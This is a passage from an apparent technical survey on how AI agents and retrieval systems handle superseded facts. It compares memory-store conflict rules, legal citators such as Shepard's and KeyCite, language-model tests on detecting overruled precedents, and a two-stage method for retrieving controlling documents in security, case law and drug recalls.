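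The usual fix is to declare in advance which relations can have only one value. Code published on docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language, resolves conflicts only among facts with such a relation. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) specifies something similar that has not yet been built. *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) describes an engine in which the operator lists sets of relations that cannot hold together. When a later document contains a conflicting relation, the engine ends the earlier one. A language model can look for further contradictions, but the engine does not depend on it. Writing such a list is manageable for a travel policy with a few dozen relations, but much harder for everything a user might mention in conversation.

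A partial amendment leaves the old rule in force for some cases. Suppose the new notice lowers the hotel limit to $150 everywhere except New York. MemStrata's rule would end the whole $200 record, even though that limit still applies in New York. Adding the city to the key would not fix this by itself, because the original notice never mentioned New York. Someone has to split the old record by place, much as the clerk split it by date.

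A language model can recognise more kinds of relation between two statements. *FadeMem* (2026), a memory design that lets old facts fade, has a model sort pairs of statements by whether they are compatible, they contradict each other, or one covers the other. When one covers the other, FadeMem merges the specific statement into the general one and condenses the details. This may suit notes about a user's hobbies, but in a body of rules the specific statement is often an exception, and losing it changes what the rules require.

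### Four ways to choose a winner

After finding a contradiction, the software must choose between the two facts. Wang groups the strategies of existing stores into four operators. Each takes two contradicting facts, returns one and writes the other to an audit row, which preserves the overwritten version. Each can fail in its own way when several processes write at once, as the contract changes did in the test versions of PostgreSQL 19.

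| Operator | How it chooses | What happens to Alice's record | Risk when several processes write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last writer wins | Takes the later entry | Amoxicillin replaces penicillin | One update overwrites another |
| Evidence-weighted merge | Takes the fact with the higher confidence score | The better-supported drug wins | Two processes act on scores that have since changed |
| Await confirmation | Asks someone outside the store | The decision waits for a clinician | The database's guarantees do not cover the outside reply |
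| Per-rule policy | Looks up a rule set in advance | The hospital's list of approved drugs decides | Someone adds a rule during the decision |

For company rules, the last writer may be a branch manager whose memo cannot override a head-office policy. A per-rule policy can rank the issuers instead, if someone has worked out the ranking. Other designs combine the strategies. *LatticeMind* (2026), a memory shared by several agents, uses software to catch mechanical conflicts, then compares the strength of the evidence, and then favors the more recent entry. It uses a language model only if those steps fail.

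Some developers would rather have the store refer conflicts to the agent or the user than resolve them automatically. When a new memory contradicts an old one, the system in *Memanto* (2026) shows both to the agent, which can replace the old one, keep it, or keep both and flag them for human review. Cheng and colleagues want to send the conflict to the user. This takes time, but automatic choices can be arbitrary. *MoM* (2026) tested cases where two reports give different locations for the same object and nothing indicates which is right. Over 140 trials, Graphiti kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of cases, and its answers matched the true location half the time. Even after a later check settled the location, its accuracy was only 39.3%. MoM's own design, which keeps both reports and marks the conflict, reached 97.9%. It was built for this situation, so the large gap is unsurprising,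 but Graphiti's result shows that a store can treat a newer report as a replacement when it merely disagrees with the older one.

### How well the stores perform

Yadav's main tests use pairs of sentences about software that differ only in one value, such as a timeout of 1,800 or 3,600 seconds. The store receives the old sentence, then the new one, then a question about the current value. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writes the answers. The table gives the share of answers that contained the superseded value when the model had to answer.

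| Test | Questions | Ordinary retrieval | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes, such as renamed functions | 30 | 40% | 3% |
| Changed settings | 20 | 35% | 0% |
| Upgraded software packages | 20 | 15% | 0% |
| Restructured programming interfaces | 20 | 35% | 0% |

Package upgrades were easier because the model could guess that the higher version number was the newer one, as it usually is. With ordinary retrieval and the option to decline, the model gave a stale value in 5% to 30% of cases and a correct one in only 20% to 43%. When it had to answer, it was right 63% to 85% of the time. Much of the accuracy gap in the paper's summary therefore comes from refusals.

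Within these tests, the rule clearly produces the gain. Switching it off while leaving the rest of MemStrata unchanged lowered average accuracy from 0.99 to 0.33. But ordinary retrieval had no dates, and only MemStrata used the order of entry. Yadav did not test the obvious simpler alternative of attaching a date to each passage and letting the model read it. Rajah's results suggest that this could help a great deal. On LongMemEval, including each fact's valid period in the prompt raised accuracy on questions about time from 0.496 to 0.881, with the same stored facts in both cases.

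The tests also favour MemStrata's extraction step. One worked example in its prompt, about a function called get_user_by_id, is word for word the first sentence of the code test, and another nearly matches the first sentence of the settings test. A near-zero error rate on such sentences doesn't show that the step would do as well on text unlike its examples.

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system that keeps whole documents instead of triples. It orders the versions of each document and stores the changes between them, which it takes from changelogs or finds by comparing the texts. A language model classifies each question as being about content, available versions or changes, and the system then searches only the right version. The developers tested it on VersionQA, their own set of 100 questions about 34 software documents. The figures Xu cites, 90% for VersionRAG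 and 58% for ordinary retrieval, come from this test with the model DeepSeek-R1 70B.

Only 60 of the 100 questions depend on the version, so the averages understate the difference. The published breakdown implies that ordinary retrieval answered 23 of those 60 correctly and VersionRAG 54. On the other 40, they scored almost the same, with 35 and 36 correct. The advantage also depends on the model. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B, ordinary retrieval scored 55% overall and VersionRAG 47%.

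VersionQA is easier than the shop's problem in one important way, because its version-specific questions name the version. One asks how stable a certain feature is in version 20.19.0 of Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript. A customer who wants to return a coat knows the date of purchase but not which version of the returns policy applies. Huwiler and colleagues acknowledge that VersionRAG cannot match calendar dates to versions, so an agent would first need to find the right version in a table of valid periods. Both sets of tests also used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may read dates and handle conflicting versions better.

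### A source record for one document

An agent that has to justify a payment needs more than a fact and its dates. Wang's table covers the value, both periods, the provenance, a confidence score and the strategy that settled any contradiction, but it has no column for the issuer, the scope or the last check. Cheng and colleagues include the source and scope in their definition of a record. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) gives each fact a verification status based on the evidence collected for it. An operator could combine these ideas in a single source record. The example below, for the notice that set the $200 hotel limit, shows the record as of 10 May 2026, after the company has moved the start of the new limit back to 1 March.

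| Field | Entry | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Finance department, which sets travel limits for the whole company | Whether the source is authoritative |
| Scope | Hotel bills of all staff, by date of stay | Which cases the rule covers and which date to use |
| Version | Hotel notice, version 1 | Exactly which text it has |
| Valid time | 1 January 2025 to 1 March 2026, end date excluded | Whether the rule applied on the night in question |
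| Transaction time | From 5 May 2026, no end recorded | When the store began to hold this version of the record |
| Replaces | Nothing | That no earlier notice needs checking |
| Replaced by | Hotel notice, version 2 ($150), in whole | Where to find the rule that follows |
| Last checked | 10 May 2026, against the finance department's register | How old the status information is |
| Basis for status | Notice of 10 March; backdating decision of 5 May | Why the record gives 1 March as the end date |

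Suppose the agent receives a bill on 10 May for a stay on 15 March, and its search returns version 1. The valid time shows that the $200 limit ended before the stay, and the "replaced by" field points to version 2, which has the $150 limit. To review the $190 bill that the agent approved on 25 April, an auditor would need the earlier state of version 1's record, which gave 1 April as the end date.

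The last two fields matter most when a record has no end date, because a blank doesn't show how recently anyone checked. An operator could accept a month-old check for a general question and require one from the same day before the agent pays a bill. The basis for status shows whether the status came from a finance department notice or from a language model's guess that two sentences conflict. Zep already keeps some of this information. According to a conference talk summary by AI Engineer (2026), it records which messages or documents caused it to give a fact an end date. A person who doubts the date can then read them.

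## Legal citators

The finance department that set the $200 hotel limit also replaced it, so one office can keep the record of both notices. Case law has no such office. American courts issue thousands of decisions a day, and any of them can weaken a decision that another court wrote decades ago. Lawyers therefore use the second of the four remedies, judging a decision by how later authorities have treated it, and they look up that history in a citator.

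### Precedent and good law

Courts in common-law countries follow precedent, deciding new cases in line with earlier decisions on similar facts. An earlier decision's weight depends on which court made it. Kirschenfeld (2016) describes the American system in *Yellow Flag Fever*, a study of citators. A federal trial court follows the Supreme Court and the appeals court for its own region, or circuit. Decisions from other circuits are only persuasive, so the judge may adopt or reject their reasoning. A ruling by the appeals court for the western states is therefore authoritative in California but not in Massachusetts.

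Lawyers call a decision "good law" if they can still rely on it. It can lose that standing in two main ways. A higher court may reverse it on appeal, which changes the outcome for the parties. Or a court may overrule it years later in an unrelated dispute, rejecting it as precedent.

Courts more often take a milder step, such as distinguishing the earlier decision (finding that it does not fit the new facts) or criticising it without having the power to overrule it. Treatment is the general term for how a later court deals with an earlier decision.

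### From citation to warning signal

According to Kirschenfeld, the American judge Joseph Story had the idea early in the nineteenth century of marking cases in a table with letters, such as D for doubted and O for overruled. Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, turned the idea into a business in 1873. According to LexisNexis, which now owns Shepard's, his lists were the only national service of their kind for about a century. The main rival to Shepard's is KeyCite, which Thomson Reuters added to its Westlaw database in the 1990s. Bloomberg Law sells a third citator, BCite.

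All three start by collecting the decisions that cite a given case. This takes some care, because a judge may write "Miranda v. Arizona, 384 U.S. 436" once and then only "in Miranda" or "id.", which means the source just cited. Someone then has to work out what each citing decision did to the cited case. According to LexisNexis, lawyers employed as editors at Shepard's read the decision and choose a phrase from a fixed list. Each phrase has a definition and a coloured signal.

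| Phrase | What the later court did | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | Relied on the decision as controlling or persuasive | Green |
| Distinguished | Found that different facts or law set the new case apart | Yellow |
| Criticised | Disagreed with the reasoning or result, perhaps without power to change its force | Yellow |
| Questioned | Doubted that the decision still holds, because of something that happened since | Orange |
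| Abrogated | Overruled it in effect but not explicitly | Red |
| Overruled in part | Expressly nullified one or more parts of its own court's decision | Red |

KeyCite uses fewer colours and more phrases. When Kirschenfeld collected data in 2015, KeyCite took its wording from the courts and published no definitions. Its yellow flag covered 57 different phrases in a set of 227 cases.

Editors also write a decision's headnotes, each of which briefly summarizes one point of law. They can then link a later decision to the point it discusses. LexisNexis attaches signals to individual headnotes, so a reader can see how courts have treated one point without going through the citations for the others. But both leading services display one overall signal at the top of the case.

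### One decision, three points of law

An overall signal leaves out which parts of a case still stand, as *Roe v. Wade* (1973) shows. The US Supreme Court held in that case that the Constitution protects a right to abortion, but it also had to decide who could bring the case. It let Jane Roe continue even though her pregnancy had ended, because pregnancies are usually over before an appeal can finish. It turned away a doctor who had joined the case while Texas was prosecuting him under the law she was challenging. In 2022, the court overruled *Roe* on abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The legal news site Above the Law notes that *Dobbs* didn't change procedural points like the one about the doctor.

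| Question for the agent | Answer in *Roe* | Can the agent still rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the US Constitution protect a right to abortion? | Yes | No, *Dobbs* overruled this point |
| Does a lawsuit over a pregnancy lapse when the pregnancy ends? | No | Yes |
| Can someone facing a state prosecution ask a federal court to strike down the law behind it? | Generally no | Yes |

An agent that discards every red-flagged case answers the abortion question correctly but loses a Supreme Court authority for the other two. An agent that ignores the flags gets those two right but gives a badly outdated answer on abortion. To answer all three correctly, an agent needs a separate status for each point of law in a case, much as it needs separate dates for each provision of a partly amended statute.

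According to Thomson Reuters' *About KeyCite Status Flags*, a red flag means that a case is no longer good law for "at least one" of its points. On a statute, it can mean repeal or just a recent amendment. LexisNexis observes that courts rarely overrule a case on every point at once, so a case with a solid red flag is often still good law on some points.

Thomson Reuters later added a striped red flag to its premium product for cases that a court has overruled in part. The flag links to the affected passage. A product manager told Legal Current, the company's blog, that researchers had wanted this "for years". Software that reads only the flag's colour would not distinguish it from a solid red flag.

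### Decisions that rest on an overruled one

A decision can also lose its legal basis without any later court mentioning it. Gallagher Law Library's *Overruling Risk* (2018) gives an example from Washington State. In *Weiss v. Lonnquist* (2013), an appeals court rejected a fired lawyer's wrongful discharge claim because she could have reported her boss to the bar association instead. The court relied on three earlier cases for the rule that an adequate alternative defeats such a claim. In 2015 the state's supreme court rejected that rule and named the three cases, but not *Weiss*. A search for later decisions that cite *Weiss* would therefore miss the 2015 decision.

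KeyCite has an "overruling risk" icon for cases that relied on an overruled decision, and Shepard's has a similar "At Risk" signal. Under both, if decision B overruled decision A on point p, and decision C relied on A for p, then C is at risk on p. A decision that cited *Roe* only on whether a lawsuit can outlast a pregnancy is therefore not at risk from *Dobbs*. According to the library, KeyCite's algorithm looks for cases that relied on the overruled one rather than marking every case that cited it. Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk* says that orange brackets mark the affected paragraphs.

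No court expressly overruled *Weiss*, so it has no end date. An agent can discover that *Weiss* no longer governs only through the links between decisions. A search can also follow those links forward to the ruling that now governs.

### How accurate the citators are

In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer published a comparison of three citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, in *Law Library Journal*. He started with 73 decisions that the federal appeals court for the western states published in January 1984, and collected the 357 later citations of them that at least one service had labelled negative. He then read the citing decisions to check the labels. All three services agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357, or 15%, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. They agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40, or 11%, as quoted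 in Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026). Filevine sells a rival citator, but its figures match those in the review. Hellyer judged that Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds.

The agreement rates make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A citation entered the sample only if at least one service had called it negative, so the sample left out the many that all three treated as harmless. Most of the negative treatments were also mild. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), a test of language models, reused 239 of the citations. About 65% of those only limited or distinguished the earlier case, and about 13% invalidated it. But the sample also left out any negative treatment that all three services had missed, and some of the errors were serious. The sample included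 four cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. Each service mislabelled at least one of the four, and one mislabelled three.

Kirschenfeld found a similar gap in a sample of 116 cases that KeyCite had marked yellow. Shepard's marked 52 of them red, 20 orange and 37 yellow, and gave the other 7 no negative signal. Some of the red signals reflected appeals in the same dispute, which the sample was meant to exclude, so the two services did not always disagree about the same event. Even so, a lawyer using only KeyCite would have seen a mild caution on dozens of cases that carried Shepard's strongest warning.

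Citators do much better when the later court states its disapproval explicitly. For NJLLA's *Three citators*, a New Jersey law librarian searched for the words "we disapprove" and compiled 30 cases that a later court had at least partly disapproved. Shepard's flagged 29 of them.

The most recent comparison, LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026), comes from a vendor and covers 1,000 cases about the admissibility of evidence, each checked in both services. Shepard's put red signals on 26 and KeyCite on 24, but these totals do not show whether the services flagged the same cases, and nobody read the decisions to find out which flags were right. The services treat ordinary cases very differently, with KeyCite leaving 77% of the cases without any flag and Shepard's 1%. Software that interprets "no flag" the same way in both would therefore misread one of them.

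### Why editors disagree

A judge's wording can fit more than one of a citator's labels. In one pair of cases from Hellyer's data, a bankruptcy court complained that the rule in *In re Matthews* led to "unintended and inequitable results" and declined to follow it. An editor could fairly record criticism, a refusal to follow, or both. Hellyer set some citations aside as ambiguous and accepted more than one label for others, but the citator services present each label as a fact.

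Editors also have to notice what a passing mention implies. Kirschenfeld describes a court that listed *Brandenburger v. Thompson* with four other cases and then said the Supreme Court had since disapproved the theory they all applied. Shepard's labelled *Brandenburger* "questioned", which fits. KeyCite labelled it "disagreed with", although the citing court had expressed no opinion of its own.

Another source of disagreement is which later decision a service puts first. In 2003 a federal appeals court overruled its own decision in *Mulhall v. Advance Security* on one point, in a footnote. When Kirschenfeld checked, both leading services had a yellow signal on *Mulhall* and listed a trial court's refusal to follow it as the most negative treatment. The labels, "declined to follow" and "criticised", described the trial court's decision accurately but did not indicate the overruling. Bad Law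 Bot, a simple program that searched decisions for standard phrases such as "overruled on other grounds", found the overruling.

A citator can be wrong about a case even if every label it shows is right. The useful record for an agent is the full list of treatments, with the court and point of law for each.

### Can language models do the classifying?

The leading citators are expensive because reading every new decision is expensive. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court decisions, wants to build a free citator with language models. Gao (2025) describes its first test in *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*. The team took 149 Supreme Court decisions that the court had later overruled and mixed them with others to make about 1,000 examples. Its software found each citation in the later opinion and gave the model the six sentences on each side of it.

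Two measures matter here. Recall (R) is the share of real overrulings that the model finds, and precision (P) is the share of its alerts that are right. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90% and an F1 score above 80%. Mistral Large was the only one with precision above 80%. Claude's precision was therefore between about 67% and 80%, so at least a fifth of its alerts were false.

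The share of false alerts would be higher in use, because the test had 15 overruled cases for every 100 others and real citations rarely overrule anything. Suppose a model has 90% recall and 75% precision at the test's ratio. It would raise about 4.5 false alerts for every 100 harmless citations. With only one overruling per 100 harmless citations, it would find an average of 0.9 overrulings and still raise 4.5 false alerts, so five out of six alerts would be wrong. This model could help editors decide what to read first, but it could not set flags unsupervised.

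Demir and Canbaz tested four models on finer distinctions, using the 239 citations from Hellyer's data. The models sorted the citations into five broad categories, from neutral to invalidated, and then into more than a dozen specific ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad categories, with 79.1% correct. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished", the most common broad label in the sample, would get about 65%. GPT-5-mini did best on the specific categories, with 67.7% correct.

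On the rarer labels, Gemini missed nine of the 30 invalidated cases. On the specific labels, GPT-5-mini recognised two of six direct overrulings and 13 of 18 cases where the later court was reporting that another court had overruled the case. The models also confused criticism of a lawyer with criticism of a precedent. In one example, a court corrected a claimant's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model recorded that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself.

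Demir and Canbaz separated bad errors from harmless ones by placing the five categories on a scale from 1 to 5 and measuring how far each answer was from the right one. Gemini was off by 0.39 on average, so its mistakes were mostly small or rare. Its error rates are in the same range as those Hellyer found for professional editors. But the comparison favors the models, because they received citations that somebody had already picked out as worth checking. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models read the whole citing decision or only the relevant paragraphs.

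*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on whole decisions. It used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which a majority in the later case had expressly overruled the earlier one. The typical overruling opinion ran to about 17,600 words. For each opinion, the models had to name every case it overruled, confirm that it overruled a particular case, and reject the impossible claim that the older case had overruled the newer one.

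| Model | Named the overruled cases | Confirmed a real overruling | Rejected a reversed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Some models named one overruled case and missed a second. Others picked a case that the opinion had only discussed, or one that did not appear in it. In one answer, a 1914 decision overruled a 1925 case, a mistake that ordinary code could catch by comparing the years. GPT-5 named the right cases in 82% of opinions since 1954 but in only 35% of the 17 opinions from before 1882.

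In the second task, the two strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, made different errors. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times, although it could often name the same overruled case when asked an open question. GPT-5 almost never answered "unknown" but denied 55 real overrulings. GPT-5's error is much worse for an agent, which may check again after an "unknown" but won't after a confident denial. The task cannot measure false alarms, because the right answer was always "true".

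Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow cues. The results for the third task support this, since a model can reject a reversed claim just by comparing dates. But the low scores on the other tasks may be due as much to the length of the opinions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, found over 90% of overrulings when Gao's team gave it only the sentences around each citation. The two tests scored different things, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the finding from agent memory that most of the gain came from listing the candidates first. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

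### Citators inside research assistants

Vendors of legal AI mostly add citator data to the model's output instead of relying on the model's memory for a case's status. LexisNexis (2025) built the At Risk signal into its assistant Protégé, so users see an orange marker when a case may rest on an overruled one. Westlaw can also produce an AI summary of a case's negative treatment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Be confident your case is built on good law*. Both features help a lawyer who looks at them before filing a brief, but an agent that files the brief itself needs the same information in a form its software can check.

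Some newer services, such as Midpage, offer treatment data that programs can request directly. Each Midpage entry has a broad category, an explanation, a supporting quotation from the citing decision, and a field for whether the citing court had authority over the point. The service does not analyse treatment by lower courts or by courts in other jurisdictions. This keeps a trial judge's criticism from looking like an overruling, but it also leaves out early signs that a precedent is losing support.

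An agent also needs to be careful when a citator shows no warning. vLex updates its citator, Cert, weekly, with exceptions for high-impact federal cases, so an ordinary overruling can go unflagged for days. According to the documentation for Paxton, an AI legal assistant, a missing badge means only that the software did not flag the case. An agent that treats a missing badge as approval may even accept an invented case, since a case that doesn't exist has no negative treatment to flag.

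Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, they tested whether AI agents could catch such errors. They gave five models 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real briefs, and planted errors in many of them, such as nonexistent cases, altered quotations and misstated holdings. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, took 15 steps per excerpt on average and found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score was only 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its alerts were false.

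None of the planted errors involved a real case that a court had since overruled, so the test measures something simpler than what a citator does. Liu and colleagues found that even the best agents lacked information in commercial databases, as do people who cannot afford a subscription. Without a citator, an agent can search public decisions for later treatment of a case, as the Free Law Project does, or decline to rely on the case.

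## Retrieving the controlling document

A citator reports what happened to a case the user has already found. An agent starts from a question, and a later document may have replaced the one that best matches the question's wording. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) adapts the citator's method to this problem in law, software security and drug regulation. The best match serves only as an anchor document, a starting point for finding the controlling document, which governs the question and has not been superseded.

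### A release note in 420th place

In Bacellar's main example, a security engineer asks whether a vulnerability in lodash, a JavaScript library, is "still unpatched". The collection holds about 2,300 documents. One is the original disclosure, which describes the vulnerability and states that no fix is available. Another is the release note for version 4.17.12, which fixed the vulnerability two months later.

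An embedding search ranks the disclosure first because the disclosure uses the same words as the question about the vulnerability. It ranks the release note about 420th because the note covers a release and a version number and shares few words with the question. If the system passes only the five best matches to the model, the model doesn't receive the note and answers that lodash is still unpatched.

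Re-ranking the search results does not help much. A re-ranker is a second model that reorders the results of the first search, so it cannot promote a document that the first search missed. Bacellar tested one on real security advisories, giving it the top 20 results from a keyword search and the top 20 from an embedding search. It put the right release note in the top five for only 23% of questions.

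### Closure and frontier

Bacellar writes d ⇝ d′ when document d′ supersedes document d. A field-specific rule decides when this holds. For software, d must be a disclosure and d′ a later release note about the same vulnerability in the same package. The relation is also transitive, so if the second version of a policy supersedes the first and the third supersedes the second, the third also supersedes the first.

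Let A be the set of anchors that an ordinary search returns. The authority closure of A adds every document that supersedes one of them:

cl(A) = A ∪ {d′ : d ⇝ d′ for some d in A}

The active frontier of a set S keeps only the documents that nothing else in S supersedes:

front(S) = {d in S : no d′ in S has d ⇝ d′}

An ordinary search returns the documents most similar to the question, but Bacellar wants the search to return front(cl(A)). In the lodash example, A contains the disclosure, cl(A) adds the release note, and taking the frontier removes the disclosure.

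The procedure has three steps:

1. Search for text that matches the question and keep the best few results as anchors.
2. Read from each anchor what it is about, such as a vulnerability's identifier, and use an index to find later documents about the same thing.
3. Drop every document that another one supersedes, and give the rest to the model.

The second step resembles MemStrata's lookup, but Bacellar runs it when a question arrives rather than when a new fact does, so nobody has to go back and mark the old document. The lookup does not depend on wording. Bacellar proves that some such step is unavoidable, because for any text-matching system, someone can construct a case in which the controlling document shares no vocabulary with the question. To succeed in that case, a system must find the document by its subject or date.

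The first step, searching for an anchor, is less essential than Bacellar's theory makes it. When the test questions included the package name and the vulnerability's identifier, a program could extract both with simple text patterns and look them up directly in the index. It found the right release note for all 159 questions this way.

### High recall with zero accuracy

Bacellar measures success with temporal compliance accuracy, or TCA. For one question, TCA is 1 if the answer is right and every superseded document in the results comes with at least one document that supersedes it. Otherwise it is 0. TCA@5 applies this test to the first five results.

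Bacellar proves that a set of results scores 1 exactly when it includes the whole active frontier and a successor to every superseded document it contains. The proof assumes that having the right documents guarantees the right answer, so in this form TCA measures the search and not the model. A set can still score 1 if it skips a version in a chain. For example, the first and third versions of a policy pass without the second, because the third supersedes the first.

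Recall, the usual measure for a search, is the share of relevant documents that it finds. Suppose an evaluator has marked the lodash disclosure as the relevant document. The search ranks it first, so recall is 1, but the release note is missing and TCA is 0. Bacellar's first theorem generalises the example. A search that ranks by text alone and returns k documents will miss the controlling document if k others resemble the question more closely. With k = 5, a database full of vulnerability disclosures can easily contain enough of them.

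The gap between recall and TCA depends on which documents the evaluator marks as relevant. If the evaluator had marked the release note, recall would also have been 0. In the security test, Bacellar scores a search by whether the release note appears in the first five results, which is recall of that note. The theorem is therefore a good reason to mark the right documents as relevant, but a weaker reason to adopt a new measure.

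### Security advisories, court cases and drug recalls

Bacellar ran the method on three collections of real documents, adding other documents to two of them as distractors. The table compares the method's TCA@5 with that of keyword search, which looks for the question's words and gives rare ones more weight, and that of embedding search, also called dense retrieval.

| Pairs of documents | Number of pairs | Size of collection | Keyword search | Embedding search | Two-stage method |
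|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure and release note | 159 | 2,318 | 0.138 | 0.270 | 0.975 |
| US Supreme Court decision and the one that overruled it | 122 | 244 | 0.893 | 0.172 | 0.926 |
| Drug label and recall notice | 500 | 3,000 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.774 |

For the security test, a language model wrote a question about each vulnerability without giving its identifier. Keyword search returned the right disclosure in the top five results for 97.5% of the questions, and the index then supplied the release note for each of those. The two-stage score is therefore also 97.5%, the same as the first search's success rate.

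Larger embedding models did no better on the security questions. In one family, the score fell from 0.264 to 0.214 as the models grew from 33 million to 335 million parameters, and none of the seven models that Bacellar compared scored above 0.283. Bacellar also had a language model write an imaginary release note for each question and searched for documents resembling it, which scored 0.151. When the questions included the vulnerability's identifier, the model copied it into all 159 imaginary notes, but none of the real notes contained it.

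None of these baselines lets a model read the disclosure and then search again for later releases of the same package. Agents routinely make such follow-up searches, which amount to the two-stage method without a special index. The results show that a single search is not enough, but they don't show how much the index adds for an agent that can keep searching.

In the court test, each question asked whether a named case, such as *Plessy v. Ferguson*, was still good law. Keyword search does well here because an opinion that overrules a case mentions it by name. Keyword search found the overruling decision for 109 of the 122 cases, compared with 113 for the two-stage method, a difference that could easily be chance. When Bacellar used keyword search for the first stage too, the two-stage score fell to 0.836, below keyword search alone. Keyword search found the overruling opinion more often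 than the original one, so requiring the original as an anchor lost some correct results.

Bacellar's collection contained only the 122 overruled decisions and 122 overruling ones. Keyword search would probably do worse in a full legal database, where many later opinions mention *Plessy* and matching keywords doesn't by itself favor the one that overruled it.

### When the model has the right document

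Bacellar also tested whether better retrieval leads to better answers. GPT-4o mini received the retrieved documents for each of the 159 security questions and had to say whether the vulnerability was patched. The correct answer was always yes. The model wrongly answered "not patched" for 39% of the questions with embedding search and 16% with the two-stage method.

When embedding search missed the release note, the model still answered correctly about 46% of the time, so it must have found the fix in another document, already known about it or guessed. The two-stage method retrieved the note for 97.5% of questions, but the model still made many mistakes, perhaps partly because the notes don't identify the vulnerability they fix. The index connects each note to the document about the vulnerability, but a model that receives only the text of both may not see the connection. An operator can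 avoid this by also telling the model which documents are connected.

A model that always answered "patched" would have scored 100% on this test. The retrieval tests have the same weakness. Every anchor in them has a successor, so they cannot measure how often the method would wrongly replace a document that is still in force.

### Where the index comes from

If none of the 159 release notes includes the identifier of the vulnerability the release fixes, the index must get the identifiers from another source. Bacellar collected advisories that linked to a release page and built the index from those pairs. The second stage therefore had the correct link for every question before the test began. The score of 0.975 shows how well the method works with a complete index, but not whether software can build one from the documents themselves.

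With real advisories, an agent may not need the second document, because the anchor may already contain the answer. The public advisory for the vulnerability in the example, OSV's *Prototype Pollution in lodash* (2019), includes the instruction to update to version 4.17.12 or later. Each advisory in GitHub's large advisory database has a field for the patched versions. The agent does need a recent copy, since one saved before the fix came out would look like the disclosure in Bacellar's example.

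Bacellar's artificial benchmark depends even more on a clean index. It has 1,000 questions about whether employees of a financial firm may trade particular shares. In the simplest case involving supersession, the firm approves a trade and later announces a blackout, a period when nobody may trade that share. The blackout notice ranks about 450th among 12,250 documents, and every text-only search scores 0 on these questions. The two-stage method scores 1.000 on the whole benchmark. As Bacellar acknowledges, this score follows from the benchmark's design. Each combination of employee and share belongs to only one question, so the index never returns an unrelated event.

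Bacellar then allowed unrelated events to involve the same employee and the same share. On the hardest questions, which involve two replacements in a row and documents from different sources, the score fell to 0.652 when the software only promoted later events. Adding ten handwritten rules about which kinds of event supersede others raised it to 0.776. An operator with well-defined events can write such rules. In case law, someone has to read the later opinion to find out that it overruled anything, and Bacellar took the court pairs from lists that other people had compiled.

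Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, 2026) decided not to search all US case law because they had no information about which cases had been overturned. They cite an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and they consider automatically detecting overturned cases an unsolved problem. Their tool instead searches earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives, some of which include alerts about overturned cases.

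Gaps in an index can also mislead a model that would have detected the replacement without the index. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) took 48 replacements from the official index of RFCs, the documents that define many internet standards, and deleted half of the links. A plain lookup then missed all 24 unlinked replacements. They also asked language models to check answers that cited the replaced documents. Given the text of both documents and no index, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24. When it was also given an index entry stating that the old document was in force, it caught one. GPT-5.5's count fell from 23 to 9.

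Shah and colleagues' test also includes controls, which Bacellar's lacks. In some, the answer correctly cites an old document for a date before its replacement existed. In others, the answer correctly cites a document that a newer one updated but did not replace. A method that always switches to the newest related document would get both kinds wrong.

### What a drug recall replaces

In the drug test, a recall notice counts as superseding the drug's approval. A typical question is whether the drug for a given illness is still approved, and the method succeeds if it finds the recall notice. But a recall usually concerns particular batches. The FDA, the US drug regulator, tells patients to compare the lot number on their medicine with the one in the notice. Recall records list the affected lot or serial numbers, according to the FDA's *Enforcement Report API Definitions*.

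The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by risk. Patients can generally keep taking a medicine under a Class II or Class III recall, the two less serious classes, unless the company or the FDA tells them otherwise. A Class III recall may involve only a minor labelling error or defective packaging. An agent that treated such a recall as the end of the drug's approval would give a false answer, and a patient who stopped treatment because of it could be harmed.

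Withdrawing an approval is a separate legal act. The eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* generally requires the FDA to notify the manufacturer and offer a hearing. Grounds include new evidence that the drug is unsafe and a lack of substantial evidence that it works. The FDA also withdraws approval when a manufacturer requests it because the drug is no longer sold, so even a withdrawal of approval does not always mean that something is wrong with the drug.

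Bacellar's drug test therefore measures whether a system can find a drug's recall notice from its label. This is useful because the notice uses words like "sterility" and "contamination" that a patient's question would not contain. But the third step of the procedure would remove the label, which is still in force. To answer properly, an agent needs the label for the approval and the notice for the lot numbers.

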